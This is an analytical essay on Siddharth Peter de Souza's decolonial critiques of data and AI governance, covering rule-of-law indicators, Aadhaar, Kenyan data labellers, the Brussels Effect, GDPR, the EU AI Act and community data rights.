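# Siddharth Peter de Souza on decolonial and Global South critiques of AI governance

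## De Souza's work and the ideas behind it

Siddharth Peter de Souza is a legal scholar who studies how laws and institutions around the world govern data and artificial intelligence (AI). He is Assistant Professor in AI and Society at the University of Warwick in England. He argues, mostly in papers with co-authors, that the rules for data and AI come largely from the Global North and carry its assumptions to places where they fit poorly. The Global North here means the rich, mostly Western states where most large technology firms and influential technology rules originate. The Global South means the countries and peoples outside them, which de Souza and his co-authors often call the majority world.

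In *Designing Indicators for a Plural Legal World* (2022), which came out of his doctorate, de Souza describes the Global South as "a political and epistemic space" (epistemic meaning to do with knowledge) that contests with the North what is valuable, inclusive and fair. He insists that "Global South" and "Global North" are not geographical terms. By this definition, the Global South can include a poor neighbourhood in a rich country and may exclude a ministry in Delhi.

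De Souza trained as a lawyer. According to his University of Warwick profile, *Siddharth de Souza*, he studied in Delhi and Cambridge, worked as a judicial clerk at the High Court of Delhi, held a fellowship at a Max Planck foundation in Heidelberg and took his doctorate at Humboldt University in Berlin. He has also been a consultant to the United Nations Development Programme and the International Development Law Organization, so he has worked with the kind of development agencies he writes about. He then held a research post at Tilburg University in the Netherlands before moving to Warwick in January 2025. From 12 May to 1 June 2026 he was a visitor at the University of Hong Kong, whose page, *Siddharth de Souza*, lists his research area as AI ethics and governance.

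Alongside his academic posts, he founded Justice Adda, a venture in India that makes legal information usable by people with no legal training. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Justice Adda* lists infographics, instruction manuals, animations and websites among its products. One product, *Law and Everyday Life*, is a 79-page toolkit that helps people aged 15 to 24 recognise legal problems; de Souza co-wrote the first chapter. Anyone who makes such materials has to start from the person with the grievance, who may never see a judge. In the book, de Souza applies the same starting point to measuring whole legal systems.

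### Measuring justice outside the courts

A rule-of-law indicator is a score, or a set of scores, for how well a country's legal system works. Large-scale attempts to measure legal systems began around the 1970s, when the legal scholars Merryman and Friedman, working with the United States Agency for International Development, set out to study them quantitatively. The World Bank followed in the 1980s with tools that treated law as a means to economic growth and mainly measured whether it protected property and provided certainty. Such scores now influence how much aid a country gets and which reforms its courts undergo, so de Souza, following the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry and others, calls indicators instruments of governance as well as of knowledge.

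De Souza objects to what the indicators count. In much of the world, several legal orders, such as state, customary and religious law, operate in one society at once. Legal pluralism is the view that this is the normal condition of law. In India, for instance, state courts apply different inheritance rules to Hindu and Muslim families, while a village dispute may go to a council of elders and never reach a court. De Souza says that development agencies have tended to regard this mix of legal orders as an obstacle to building a strong state, and he suspects that the same prejudice is built into the indicators.

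To show how, he sketches a hypothetical indicator made up of pending cases, judges per head, the speed of judgments, and the courts' independence and budgets. All of these describe the supply of justice by state institutions. Suppose two districts each have ten judges and a thousand disputes a year. In the first, 800 disputes go to court and the judges finish 600, which leaves a backlog of 200. In the second, only 100 go to court and the judges finish 95, which leaves a backlog of five. The second district scores far better on backlog and speed, but the indicator covers only a tenth of its disputes.

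The elders may settle the other 900 disputes within a week, free of charge, on terms both sides accept. Or the courthouse may be a day's journey away, and the elders may refuse to hear a widow's claim to her husband's land. The score is the same either way. A donor who relies on it will pay for more judges in the first district and leave the second alone, which might be right if the elders are settling the disputes but would be badly wrong if people like the widow can't get a hearing.

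Real indices are better than this caricature, but they still have the gap. De Souza assesses six of them, including the World Bank's governance indicators, the Ibrahim Index of African Governance and the Rule of Law Index of the World Justice Project, a research organisation. The Rule of Law Index does much more than count judges. It draws on more than 152,000 household surveys and 3,400 expert surveys. The World Justice Project also recognises informal justice as a ninth factor of the rule of law and collects data on it. But its *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025) explains that the published scores and rankings leave this factor out so that comparisons between countries are meaningful.

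This supports about half of de Souza's charge. The people who built the index left out customary and religious justice for a respectable reason: they could not compare it systematically across countries. They plainly do not think it unimportant. Still, ministers and donors read rankings, and a factor outside the ranking gives them little to act on. The demand for comparability therefore excludes these forms of justice even if nobody believes that Western courts are superior.

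De Souza's strategy, which he calls "persistence", is to stay in the argument over indicators and offer better ones. He still uses numbers, and opens the book with a 2019 estimate by an international Task Force on Justice that 5.1 billion people lack meaningful access to justice. His proposal, the Justice Capabilities Framework, works from the bottom up, starting with the experiences of people with grievances and the various places where they take them. I expect any statistician would say that this approach still has the comparability problem, since a measure that fits one district's practices closely is harder to use for ranking countries.

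 Someone who only wants to repair justice in that district may not miss the ranking.

### From indicators to data

At Tilburg, de Souza joined the Global Data Justice project, which the European Research Council funded from March 2018 to February 2023. The project studied datafication, the turning of people's lives, work and surroundings into data that others can store, analyse and act on. India's Aadhaar, one of the largest biometric identity programmes in the world, is a clear example. The state records people's fingerprints, and officials use the records to check who may receive food rations and fuel subsidies. *Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (de Souza, Mukiri Smith and Taylor, 2024) points out that marginalised people who could not register lost access to welfare, and that an amendment in 2019 opened the database to private companies.

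Privacy law addresses only part of what went wrong there. India's Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right but still upheld Aadhaar, so a family could have its right confirmed and still go without rice. The research field of data justice covers the rest, namely whether people are treated fairly in how data makes them visible, represents them and affects them. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, say the term marks a shift in what is at stake, beyond digital rights and towards social justice.

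The Tilburg project defined the idea more precisely. Its plan, on the European Union's research database CORDIS, starts from the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be. The plan divides data justice into three freedoms, concerning visibility, engagement with technology, and non-discrimination. For a family on rations, the first would mean being visible to the welfare office but not to a company they have never dealt with. The second would let them refuse the fingerprint scan and still get their food. Under the third, the harm from a failed registration would not fall on those who were already worst off.

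These freedoms are in tension, which is why the researchers wanted them in one framework. A person who appears in no database may escape surveillance but also miss a vaccination. In *Socializing Data Value*, De Souza and Martin (2021) wrote that "previously digitally invisible" places and populations were now part of a data revolution. They warned that nobody had a clear idea how to widen its benefits without also amplifying discrimination and power imbalances.

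The evidence behind this is mostly qualitative. The project's report, CORDIS's *Global data justice in the era of big data*, describes focus groups and interviews in Kenya on biometric registration and mobile finance, interviews with the people who shape Singapore's data economy, and a study of how humanitarian agencies set standards for identity systems. A separate study used browser tests in more than 50 countries to find out which trackers load on each country's websites. Members of the team also wrote *Governing data* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022) for the European Parliament, with de Souza as a co-author. It assesses the European Union's data strategy. Fieldwork of this kind is a good way to find out what people want from data governance (the laws, institutions and practices that decide who may collect, share and use data, and for what), but it cannot measure how common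 those wants are.

This work raises almost the same worry as the book. De Souza and colleagues observe that scholars and journalists pay great attention to regulation in Europe, the United States and China, and tend to analyse rules made anywhere else by comparing them with those three. A data law in Nairobi is then judged by how closely it resembles a European one, much as the district in the example was judged by its courts. But unlike the indicators, which harmed people by leaving them uncounted, a biometric database can harm people by recording them too thoroughly.

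### Coloniality and the decolonial

In the 2024 paper the authors give this pattern a historical explanation. Coloniality is their word, taken from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, for relations of power and knowledge that formed under colonial rule and persist after it has ended. Quijano identified four areas of control:

- the economy, through dispossession and the exploitation of labour and natural resources
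- authority, meaning institutions
- gender and sexuality, including family and education
- knowledge and subjectivity, meaning how people understand the world and themselves

De Souza and colleagues discuss the economy, institutions and knowledge. They do not give gender and sexuality similar treatment, although they cite feminist work on data by Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami.

Their first example is economic. In July 2023, petitioners asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate the conditions of workers who had labelled data for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The workers earned about two dollars an hour and sorted violent, racist and sexist material without adequate preparation or safeguards. Kenya had been independent for about sixty years, but the authors argue that colonial dispossession left some countries poor and their regulators weak, and that technology firms now profit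 from both.

It is fair to ask how much colonial history explains here. The low pay and missing safeguards are real, and they would be wrong whatever their origin. The authors' other example of cheap data labour is Venezuela, which has been independent for two centuries and whose workers turned to labelling data after a recent economic collapse. Colonialism may well have played some part there, but it is much more distant than in Kenya.

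Decolonial work aims to expose and undo coloniality, both in institutions and in what counts as knowledge. A small example from the same paper is the Kiswahili Digital Rights Project, which the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola has worked on. The project translated key terms about digital rights from English into Kiswahili and gave people contexts in which to use them, so that communities in East Africa could argue for their rights without depending on English. People have to be able to follow a debate before they can change its concepts, so translation helps, though a sceptic could fairly object that the translated concepts are still English.

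In his 2022 book, de Souza wanted to stay in conversation with the makers of indicators and improve their tools. Two years later, he and two co-authors wrote about "dismantling hegemonic structures", including the World Bank's. The change in tone is striking, but it may not reflect a change in de Souza's own views, since he wrote the later paper with others.

That paper, the first of the main publications of 2024 to 2026, introduces a special issue of ten articles on decolonising data law. In *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (2025), Linnet Taylor, de Souza, Aaron Martin and Joan López Solano propose four benchmarks for just governance of data and AI; the article went online in January 2025 and is now dated 2026. The group replied to commentators that September in *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people* (2025). In *Rebooting the global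 consensus* (2025), de Souza and Taylor trace how civil society organisations assert the norm "nothing about us without us". De Souza and Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, also wrote an article for the website Tech Policy Press on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that many governments are now building.

In that article, *Inclusive Digital Public Infrastructure Expands Public Power and Value* (2025), Schoemaker and de Souza ask who "the public" in "digital public infrastructure" is, and who gets to define it. They are wary of attempts to package such systems "in a box" for use anywhere, and they want builders to begin by mapping everyone affected, especially marginalised groups. Their example of good practice is PIX, the payment system of Brazil's central bank, where banks, payment providers and consumer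 organisations meet every quarter to give the bank feedback. By their own standard, this is a modest example, because giving feedback carries less power than making decisions. Consumer organisations may speak for some of the people whom banks overlook, but the article mentions no separate seat for Brazilians without a bank account.

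## The argument that rules made in the North carry colonial power

"Decolonial Data Law and Governance" introduces a special issue, so de Souza and colleagues spend much of it discussing other people's articles and never set out their own case step by step. It comes to roughly this:

1. Data embodies relations between people and is more than a commodity for firms to trade.
2. The costs of the data economy fall on people who have little power to refuse them.
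3. Europe, the United States and China set most of the rules.
4. Those rules spread to other countries through trade pressure, legal copying and aid.
5. They carry assumptions about markets with them and displace local knowledge.
6. Fair data governance therefore requires decolonising, which means undoing the structures that give a few states and firms this power.

The claim that data embodies social relations is the easiest to accept. One example in the paper comes from Amnesty International, which documented how Israel uses facial recognition to control Palestinians' movements in the occupied territories. Putting a price on those face scans would do very little to explain what is wrong there. European lawmakers already accept much of this claim, since they give people rights over data about themselves even after a company has collected it. The dispute with them is over the later claims.

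### Who bears the costs

The main evidence of harm to workers comes from Kenya. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in East Africa, to label toxic text so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, according to Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Business Today's *Kenyan OpenAI Workers Fight for Safer Workplaces, Higher Pay*. Sama answered that it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage, but even if true, this doesn't address the complaint about the work itself, which included reading descriptions of bestiality all week. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, according to Truthout's *Kenyan workers who trained ChatGPT demand govt investigate work conditions*.

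Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, did fieldwork at three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda. They heard alarming accounts of low wages and insecure work at the company, which presents itself as an ethical employer of disadvantaged people. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on labour standards, gave Sama no points at first, though the company later made changes.

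In their July 2023 petition, the former workers asked the National Assembly's petitions committee to investigate Sama and the other firms that do such outsourced work for big technology companies and to examine what the Ministry of Labour had done to protect them, as Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* reports. They also asked for a law on outsourcing harmful technology work, according to The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*.

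Nothing seems to have come of the data labellers' petition. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions that reached the House between November 2022 and 20 August 2026, and theirs isn't among them. Most likely, nobody ever presented it. Parliament has acted on other petitions involving technology, so slowness or lack of interest alone doesn't explain the absence. A petition to ban TikTok reached the House a month after the labellers filed theirs, and members adopted the committee's report on it in February 2026. Motorcycle riders who find work through apps got a report and a vote in under seven months.

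Meanwhile, Kenyan politicians were courting the company. Adar (2024), in *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity*, reported that the chair of the Assembly's technology committee visited Sama's centre in April 2024, and that the committee promised legal reforms to win Kenya a bigger share of the $262 billion global outsourcing market. Thirty-five technology workers later went to court to stop a bill that the Senate had already passed. They said the President had promised in December 2024 to change the law to shield Sama from lawsuits. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, they also said the Majority Leader had confirmed that technology firms had threatened to pull out of Kenya unless the bill went through.

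This is better evidence for de Souza and his co-authors than anything they had in 2024. If firms can get a bill by threatening to leave, a worker's formal freedom to complain is worth little. But it also complicates their account, because elected Kenyans are doing much to keep labour cheap. The courts have been less favourable to the companies. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. But Joan Kinyua, who organises data workers, said in AI Now Institute's *Joan Kinyua Human Capital* that the case was still going on, and she thinks naming and shaming companies works better than the law.

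The other example concerns water. Data centres use large amounts of it for cooling, and the authors argue that technology firms build them in the majority world because water and electricity are cheaper there and environmental rules are looser. People in Chile and Uruguay protested in 2023 because they feared that the centres would compete with households and farms for water in a drought. The paper gives no figures for how much water the centres would have used. In Chile, at least, opponents had some power to refuse. An environmental court partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre in Santiago in February 2024, and later that year Google said it would rework the project.

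### How a European law reached Nairobi

The account of how rules travel relies heavily on the Brussels Effect, the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU's borders through the size of its market and the copying of its laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term and described the mechanism in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012).

Suppose a call centre in Nairobi wants to work for a Dutch insurer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a strict rule written for its own market, has applied since May 2018. It allows the insurer to send customers' files to Kenya only if the data stays protected there, so the insurer writes European duties into the contract. The call centre could handle Dutch files strictly and Kenyan files loosely, but running one system is often cheaper. Through this de facto effect, European rules shape what happens in a Nairobi office without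 any action by Kenya's Parliament.

The de jure effect comes when the law changes. Firms and the government both have reasons to want a law that looks European. Firms that have already paid to comply would like their local competitors to bear the same costs. The government would like the European Commission to declare its law "adequate", because data can then flow in from Europe without special contracts.

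Kenya's President signed the Data Protection Act on 8 November 2019. Rutenberg, who directs a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, writes in *Kenya follows the path of European-style Data Protection* that the Act has many similarities with the GDPR and some features made for Kenya. The two laws share their basic principles, but the consultancy Rödl & Partner warns in *The Kenya Data Protection Act 2019 and General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) that a company complying with one does not automatically comply with the other.

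Other governments have been more open about the copying. *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, by Boshe and Goberna Caride in the same special issue, shows that Mauritius amended its law in 2018 partly to comply with the GDPR. Nigeria went further. Under the rules that preceded its 2023 Act, the GDPR and European judgments on it had "persuasive effect" wherever the Nigerian rules were silent.

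De Souza and colleagues also see aid as a way of reproducing old hierarchies in the name of development. They point out that the World Bank pays for biometric identity systems in the majority world and promotes policies that stress the economic benefits of reusing data. Germany's development agency, GIZ, helps African governments write data protection laws while helping the same governments digitise their identity systems. This pairing may also be innocent, since a donor who paid for a fingerprint database and took no interest in a privacy law would deserve more criticism. The important question is who drafts the law, and there is little evidence about that. The Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments make reform pledges, lists GIZ, Britain's foreign office, Microsoft and Amazon among the partners in a Kenyan commitment on digital governance. The list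 also includes Kenyan legal and civil society groups, but it does not show whose wording ended up in the text.

### Forced or free to choose

De Souza and colleagues write that countries "often have no choice" but to adopt laws like the GDPR if they want to protect their trade with the EU. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, make a similar argument about AI, writing that African states are "forced to adopt" norms that others drafted, as colonies once received the legal codes of their rulers. ITIF, a think tank with quite different politics that worries about regulation hindering innovation, also accuses the EU of coercion through market access in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026). European policymakers celebrate the same process as the voluntary adoption of their values. The argument from coercion can equally be used to argue for having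 hardly any rules.

Kenya's experience doesn't fit the "no choice" claim very well. Rutenberg says the Act took more than a decade to develop, so work on it began well before the GDPR. The final push came from inside the country, where the government was registering citizens for a new identity scheme, Huduma Namba, and opponents worried about what would happen to their data. *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, published by the country's sports and heritage ministry, acknowledges that these concerns sped up the law and describes the Act as giving effect to the right to privacy in Kenya's own constitution.

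Some of the rest comes from laziness or a shortage of staff. A critic in The Standard's *Kenya data protection act still way off the mark* complains that Kenyan lawmakers copy and paste Western laws because it is quick and they have done no research of their own. A small drafting office facing a deadline will copy a well-known model in this way without being coerced or giving the choice much thought.

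Trade pressure is also weaker than the authors suggest, because Article 46 of the GDPR lets European companies send data to a country without an adequate law if they use approved contract clauses or similar safeguards. India's outsourcing industry served European clients for years before India passed a general data protection law in 2023. The authors could rightly answer that India is far larger than Kenya, and that contract clauses cost money and put off small clients. Those points show that a European-style law is advantageous for Kenya, but not that Kenya has no alternative.

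Their argument probably doesn't need coercion. Their deeper complaint is that people live under rules they had no part in writing, which is equally true when their own government copies the rules willingly. In their case against the outsourcing bill, the workers complain that Kenya's own Senate held no public hearings. A claim about unequal bargaining power and limited participation would be easier to defend than "no choice" and would take very little away from the argument.

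### Markets, rights and local knowledge

The paper's boldest claim is that the GDPR's main function is to promote market interests rather than to protect rights. The authors argue that Article 22 allows automated decisions with limited protections, and that Articles 44 to 50 encourage transferring data abroad over keeping it at home. In their view, both help transnational companies extract data from majority-world countries.

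Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the company must at least let the person get a human to intervene, put their side and contest the result. A bank could therefore refuse a loan by algorithm and offer a human review afterwards, which many applicants would never request. The exceptions are wide, and "limited protections" is a reasonable description of them, but a poor one of the Article as a whole, since without it the bank would owe the applicant no review.

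The claim about Articles 44 to 50 is weaker, because these articles set conditions on exporting data from Europe and none on the data that European or American firms bring out of Kenya. Article 44 permits transfers out of the EU only on the conditions that follow, and its stated purpose is to keep people's protection from being undermined. Article 45 covers countries whose laws the Commission finds adequate, and Articles 46 and 47 cover safeguards such as contract clauses and binding rules within a corporate group. Article 48 restricts handing data over to foreign courts and authorities. Article 49 lists exceptions, including explicit consent, and Article 50 deals with cooperation between regulators.

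Kenya copied the idea. Its 2019 Act requires anyone sending personal data abroad to show that appropriate safeguards exist, as Labhuram and Butera (2021) explain in *Crafting a Comprehensive Kenyan IPDT Framework*. The restriction exists because a data protection law is pointless if a company can escape it by moving the data to another country. It is more permissive than a rule that data must stay in the country, which is the comparison Labhuram and Butera have in mind, but stricter than having no rule.

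European judges have also enforced the EU's rules on data transfers even when this harmed trade. The EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement under which companies sent data to the United States, because it violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *The Brussels Effect 2.0* (2023) recounts that the case came from a challenge by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist. The ruling suggests that the transfer rules do not mainly serve markets.

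A narrower version of the claim still holds. Article 1 gives the GDPR two aims, protecting people's fundamental rights and keeping personal data moving freely within the EU. The law lets companies collect and profit from data as long as they follow its rules. It also gives its rights to individuals, so it offers little help to someone who thinks a village should be able to refuse, as a group, the collection of data about its members.

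The African Union's 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data accommodates that idea better, because it requires data processing to respect the rights of local communities as well as those of individuals. Yet Kenya had not ratified the convention by 2020, and Laibuta (2020), in *Two years on*, wrote that a mention of the GDPR would get a livelier response from a Kenyan than a mention of the African documents. Here a European model did displace an African one, at least in people's attention, which supports the authors' argument more directly than their reading of the GDPR does.

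The example of a treaty by African governments doesn't quite show that European rules displace local knowledge, because such a treaty may not reflect what people in a Kenyan town think about fingerprint databases. De Souza and colleagues admit that finding out which norms communities value would take research, and that local norms may carry coloniality themselves. They may be right that something has been lost, but no one has yet established what it was, so this is the least well supported step in their argument so far.

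Copied laws can also be useful. A Kenyan with a complaint against a lender may care more about whether the regulator responds than about where the law's wording came from. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, which compares the two countries' regulators, finds measurable progress on enforcement in Kenya, while Nigeria still struggles with the basics. It treats alignment with the GDPR as something both countries can build on.

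The labellers' case bears on whether fair governance requires decolonising. They asked for an inquiry and a law, and Kenya's Parliament could provide both. Ordinary reform within Kenya looks insufficient, however, because firms have threatened to leave. If Kenya alone raises its standards, the work can move to a country that hasn't, and no Kenyan law will stop it. The paper's claim that the problem lies in the structure of the market is therefore well founded. It is much less clear that the remedy must also include a change in what counts as knowledge, since an international agreement on data workers' pay and conditions could help the labellers without it.

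### The AI Act as a test

The paper came out in March 2024, two months before EU governments gave the Artificial Intelligence Act their final approval. De Souza and colleagues reported that scholars expected the Act to spread as the GDPR had, partly because the EU would promote it in trade negotiations. They feared that other countries would import a single standard and its gaps without adapting it. They also worried that European firms would sell abroad systems they could not use at home.

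The EU has since delayed part of its own model, so a government that copied the 2024 text would have adopted a timetable that the EU later abandoned. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives welfare. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products already covered by safety laws, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

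Some governments have still followed the general design. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would sort systems by risk, put extra duties on high-risk ones and create an independent AI Commissioner, according to the accountancy firm EY (2026). Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that also grades systems by risk. In the special issue, Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta had already criticised the Brazilian drafting for ignoring the country's social conditions and putting too much weight on free markets and innovation. South Korea, which is not really part of the Global South, has had an AI law with special duties for "high-impact" systems since January 2026.

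Other countries have declined. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. India's government published guidelines that November and saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. South Africa's position is less clear, because its communications minister withdrew a draft policy in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated, as SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) recounts. Officials had used generative AI to write the draft and hadn't checked the results.

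The AI Act has spread only in part, and more slowly than the GDPR's example would have suggested. One reason is that the EU has competition. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute describes a fortnight in July 2026 when the United Nations opened a global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, the head of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body anchored in the United States, and China launched a cooperation body aimed at the Global South. He thinks states with little capacity are being invited to pick a patron. The 2024 paper anticipated some of this when it warned of a "Washington or Bletchley Park effect" and noted that China sets standards through its technology exports. But the more China matters, the less European colonialism can explain, and the argument becomes one about powerful states in general.

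Ownership of AI technology may matter more than any of these texts. Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to SAIIA, a South African foreign policy institute. A country can pass its own AI law and still depend on foreign companies for machines, models and technical standards.

Trade unions have raised concerns about the Kenyan bill. *Kenya's AI Bill must put workers at the centre*, an opinion piece in The Standard, argues that the bill recognises some risks from AI but does too little for data annotators and content moderators. The European Act has the same gap, because it regulates AI systems and leaves the working conditions of the people who label their training data to other laws. If Kenyan drafters started from the Act, they started from a text that did not cover the issue that had brought former Sama workers to Parliament. They could have added it, but a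 government that wants more outsourcing work had its own reasons not to.

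## What plural and participatory governance would mean

De Souza and his co-authors want lawmakers to start with the people whom a technology affects. Kenya's drafters, for example, might have written a different AI bill if they had begun by asking the data labellers what they needed. The outlook behind this approach, which De Souza and his co-authors call pluriversality, is that there are many valid ways of knowing and ordering the world, so no single one should set the rules for all.

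De Souza and colleagues describe plural governance with a phrase from the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, "a world where many worlds fit". They also quote a stronger claim, that reality consists of many kinds of worlds. For policy, the more modest claim that different groups know different things seems to be enough. Officials can accept that a bank and a fishing village each know something about lending that the other doesn't, and give both a say in the rules on credit data, without deciding whether they inhabit different realities.

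Even the modest claim goes further than tolerance. Suppose a clan regards a map of its burial sites as belonging to the clan. A tolerant data law would grant the clan an exemption but still allow only individuals and companies to hold rights over data. Under a plural law, the clan itself could hold the right, and its members would have helped decide what that right contains. Legal pluralism is a similar idea, but it describes the several legal orders that people already live under, whereas pluriversality is a view about who should shape them.

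Critics may suspect relativism, since if every way of ordering the world is valid, nobody can call any of them unjust. But accepting many ways of ordering the world does not mean accepting all of them. In *Critical Data Governance*, another article in the 2024 special issue, Raghunath answers the charge with "perspectival realism", an idea from the sociologist Julian Go. On this view, people in different positions see different parts of one social world. A ration officer sees how many transactions went through today, while a woman in the queue sees who went home without rice. Both are right, and an account that leaves her out is worse for it. This is a good answer to relativism, although it is hard to reconcile with the claim that reality consists of many worlds.

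Pluriversality also differs from national sovereignty, though governments have an interest in treating the two as the same. If India writes its own data rules, the world gains another set of rules, but every community in India may still live under the same set. Raghunath would prefer to base data governance on relations between individuals and communities rather than on states or technology companies.

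The principle that no single order should rule everyone is itself a rule for everyone. This need not be a serious problem for pluralists, but anyone who holds the principle already accepts one universal rule, and so can't reject another merely because it is universal.

### Community rights and Kiswahili

The authors cite the African Union's 2014 data convention, usually called the Malabo Convention, as one of their examples of a law that makes room for local values, because it mentions community rights. The adopted wording is weaker than they suggest. Article 8 requires data processing to respect the rights of individuals while "recognizing" the state's powers, local communities' rights, and the reasons why businesses were set up. This places communities alongside the state and businesses, the two parties most likely to want their data. The article doesn't define a local community or give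 one a way to object.

African governments have also done little with it. The convention came into force only in June 2023, nine years after its adoption, and by 2026 just 20 of 55 African countries had ratified it, according to the Youth Democracy Cohort. Boshe and Goberna Caride found that no data protection law adopted in the region reflected the requirement on communities.

Plural and participatory governance could give communities a say before an AI system is used on them. Suppose a mobile lender scores farmers partly by how reliably their neighbours repay. A law built on individual consent lets each borrower object to the use of their own records, but it doesn't let anyone object on behalf of a village whose scores the formula lowers as a whole. A regulator who took community rights seriously would have to work out who counts as part of the village, then give the village a hearing before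 the lender started using the system.

Some scholars go further and say that African societies are communal, so the idea of individual rights is foreign to them. Boshe and Goberna Caride point out that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains no right to privacy, but that almost every African constitution does. A regulator who assumed that Africans care little for individual privacy would be imposing a single view on a whole continent, as pluralists object to Europeans doing.

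The Kiswahili Digital Rights Project is a more modest and more convincing example. Nyabola (2024), in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, traces it to the 2019 campaign against Kenya's Huduma Namba identity scheme. Campaigners who spoke to crowds in Kiswahili kept having to switch to English for "privacy" and "surveillance". Language experts from Kenya and Tanzania then agreed on Kiswahili versions of 52 terms. The project printed them on playing cards, wrote a teaching manual, ran workshops for 54 teachers and started a prize for science fiction in Kiswahili. These figures measure how widely the materials spread, but not whether anyone has used them to claim a right. Checks on the method's effectiveness were planned but had not been carried out when Nyabola wrote.

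The project still addresses a real gap. Kiswahili is an official language of Kenya, yet Nyabola found no official Kiswahili version of the Data Protection Act, or even of the constitution. Consent is one of the law's main safeguards, but it does little to protect someone who can't understand the form. Nyabola cites a study of telemedicine in which Kenyan patients could not give informed consent because key terms had no clear translation. Kenya's mobile money companies have long offered Kiswahili menus, so the obstacle is hardly technical. A regulator could begin by publishing the Act, the complaint form and model consent notices in the languages people speak, then hold hearings in those languages before drafting the next law.

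Translation has limits. Tanzania has done far more than Kenya to develop technical Kiswahili, but passed a data protection law only in 2022. Kiswahili can also crowd out smaller languages, and Nyabola acknowledges critics who point out that Amharic was imposed on other peoples in Ethiopia. The project included speakers of Sheng, the street language of young people in Nairobi, and Nyabola sees Kiswahili as a bridge to other African languages, with Somali and isiZulu versions under way. Starting with Kiswahili is reasonable, but speakers of smaller languages who receive the law in Kiswahili still don't have it in their own language.

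### Aadhaar and the claims of states

Aadhaar is a hard case for this approach because Indians built it for India's own welfare system. According to Mishra's *Data as a national asset*, Nandan Nilekani, a former chief executive of the Indian software company Infosys, first led the authority that runs Aadhaar, which operated without its own statute from 2009 until 2016. Yet de Souza and colleagues criticize Aadhaar for excluding people from welfare.

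They connect Aadhaar to the North through aid. The World Bank and the Gates Foundation praised it, and Bill Gates said in 2018 that his foundation was paying for the Bank to take the approach to other countries. This matters for those countries, but it doesn't explain the exclusions in India, which would have been just as bad without any foreign interest. The authors seem to see this, since they accept that local norms can be colonial too. They are right, but if every oppressive system counts as colonial, wherever it comes from, then "coloniality" means little more than domination.

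A similar doubt applies to data localisation, a requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. De Souza and colleagues call it a possible antidote to coloniality "where equitably enforced", since it limits the flow of data to companies in Europe, the United States and China that would profit from it. Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria have such provisions, and Kenya's government can order that some kinds of personal data stay in the country for strategic reasons. The benefit depends mostly on equitable enforcement. An American company may own the server in Nairobi, and the Kenyan police will find it easier to reach than one in Dublin. De Souza and colleagues also describe how China, India and Russia tie localisation to nationalism and treat data as a resource for control.

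Mishra describes a 2019 Indian bill that would have required companies to keep sensitive personal data in the country, and to process data only there if the government declared it "critical". A parliamentary committee defended the rule as good for national security, privacy, jobs and India's bargaining power. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and dropped the requirement from its replacement, reportedly after complaints from industry. By August 2023 it proposed only to list countries to which it might restrict data transfers.

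The idea of data as national property lasted longer. A draft e-commerce policy from 2019 compared Indian data to an Indian coal mine, to which foreigners have no claim. Under this view, the people the data describes have little claim to it either. The government's Economic Survey for 2018–19 proposed giving private companies access to selected public databases for profit. Mukesh Ambani, whose company Reliance dominates Indian telecoms, said data colonisation was as bad as the old kind. In April 2020, Meta bought about a tenth of Reliance's digital business. Mishra concludes that the Indian state opposes data extraction by foreign companies but keeps the logic of extraction for its own companies. In their introduction to the article, De Souza and colleagues add that such a claim to sovereignty can oppress marginalised groups.

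*India as a Post-Colonial Digital Developmental State* (2025) similarly argues that the state, as well as technology firms, continues colonial patterns by using digital tools to strengthen its control. In *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* (2026), Neha Mishra and Agarwal also find that the government still views data that does not identify anyone mainly as a national economic resource, to be shared for the benefit of Indian companies.

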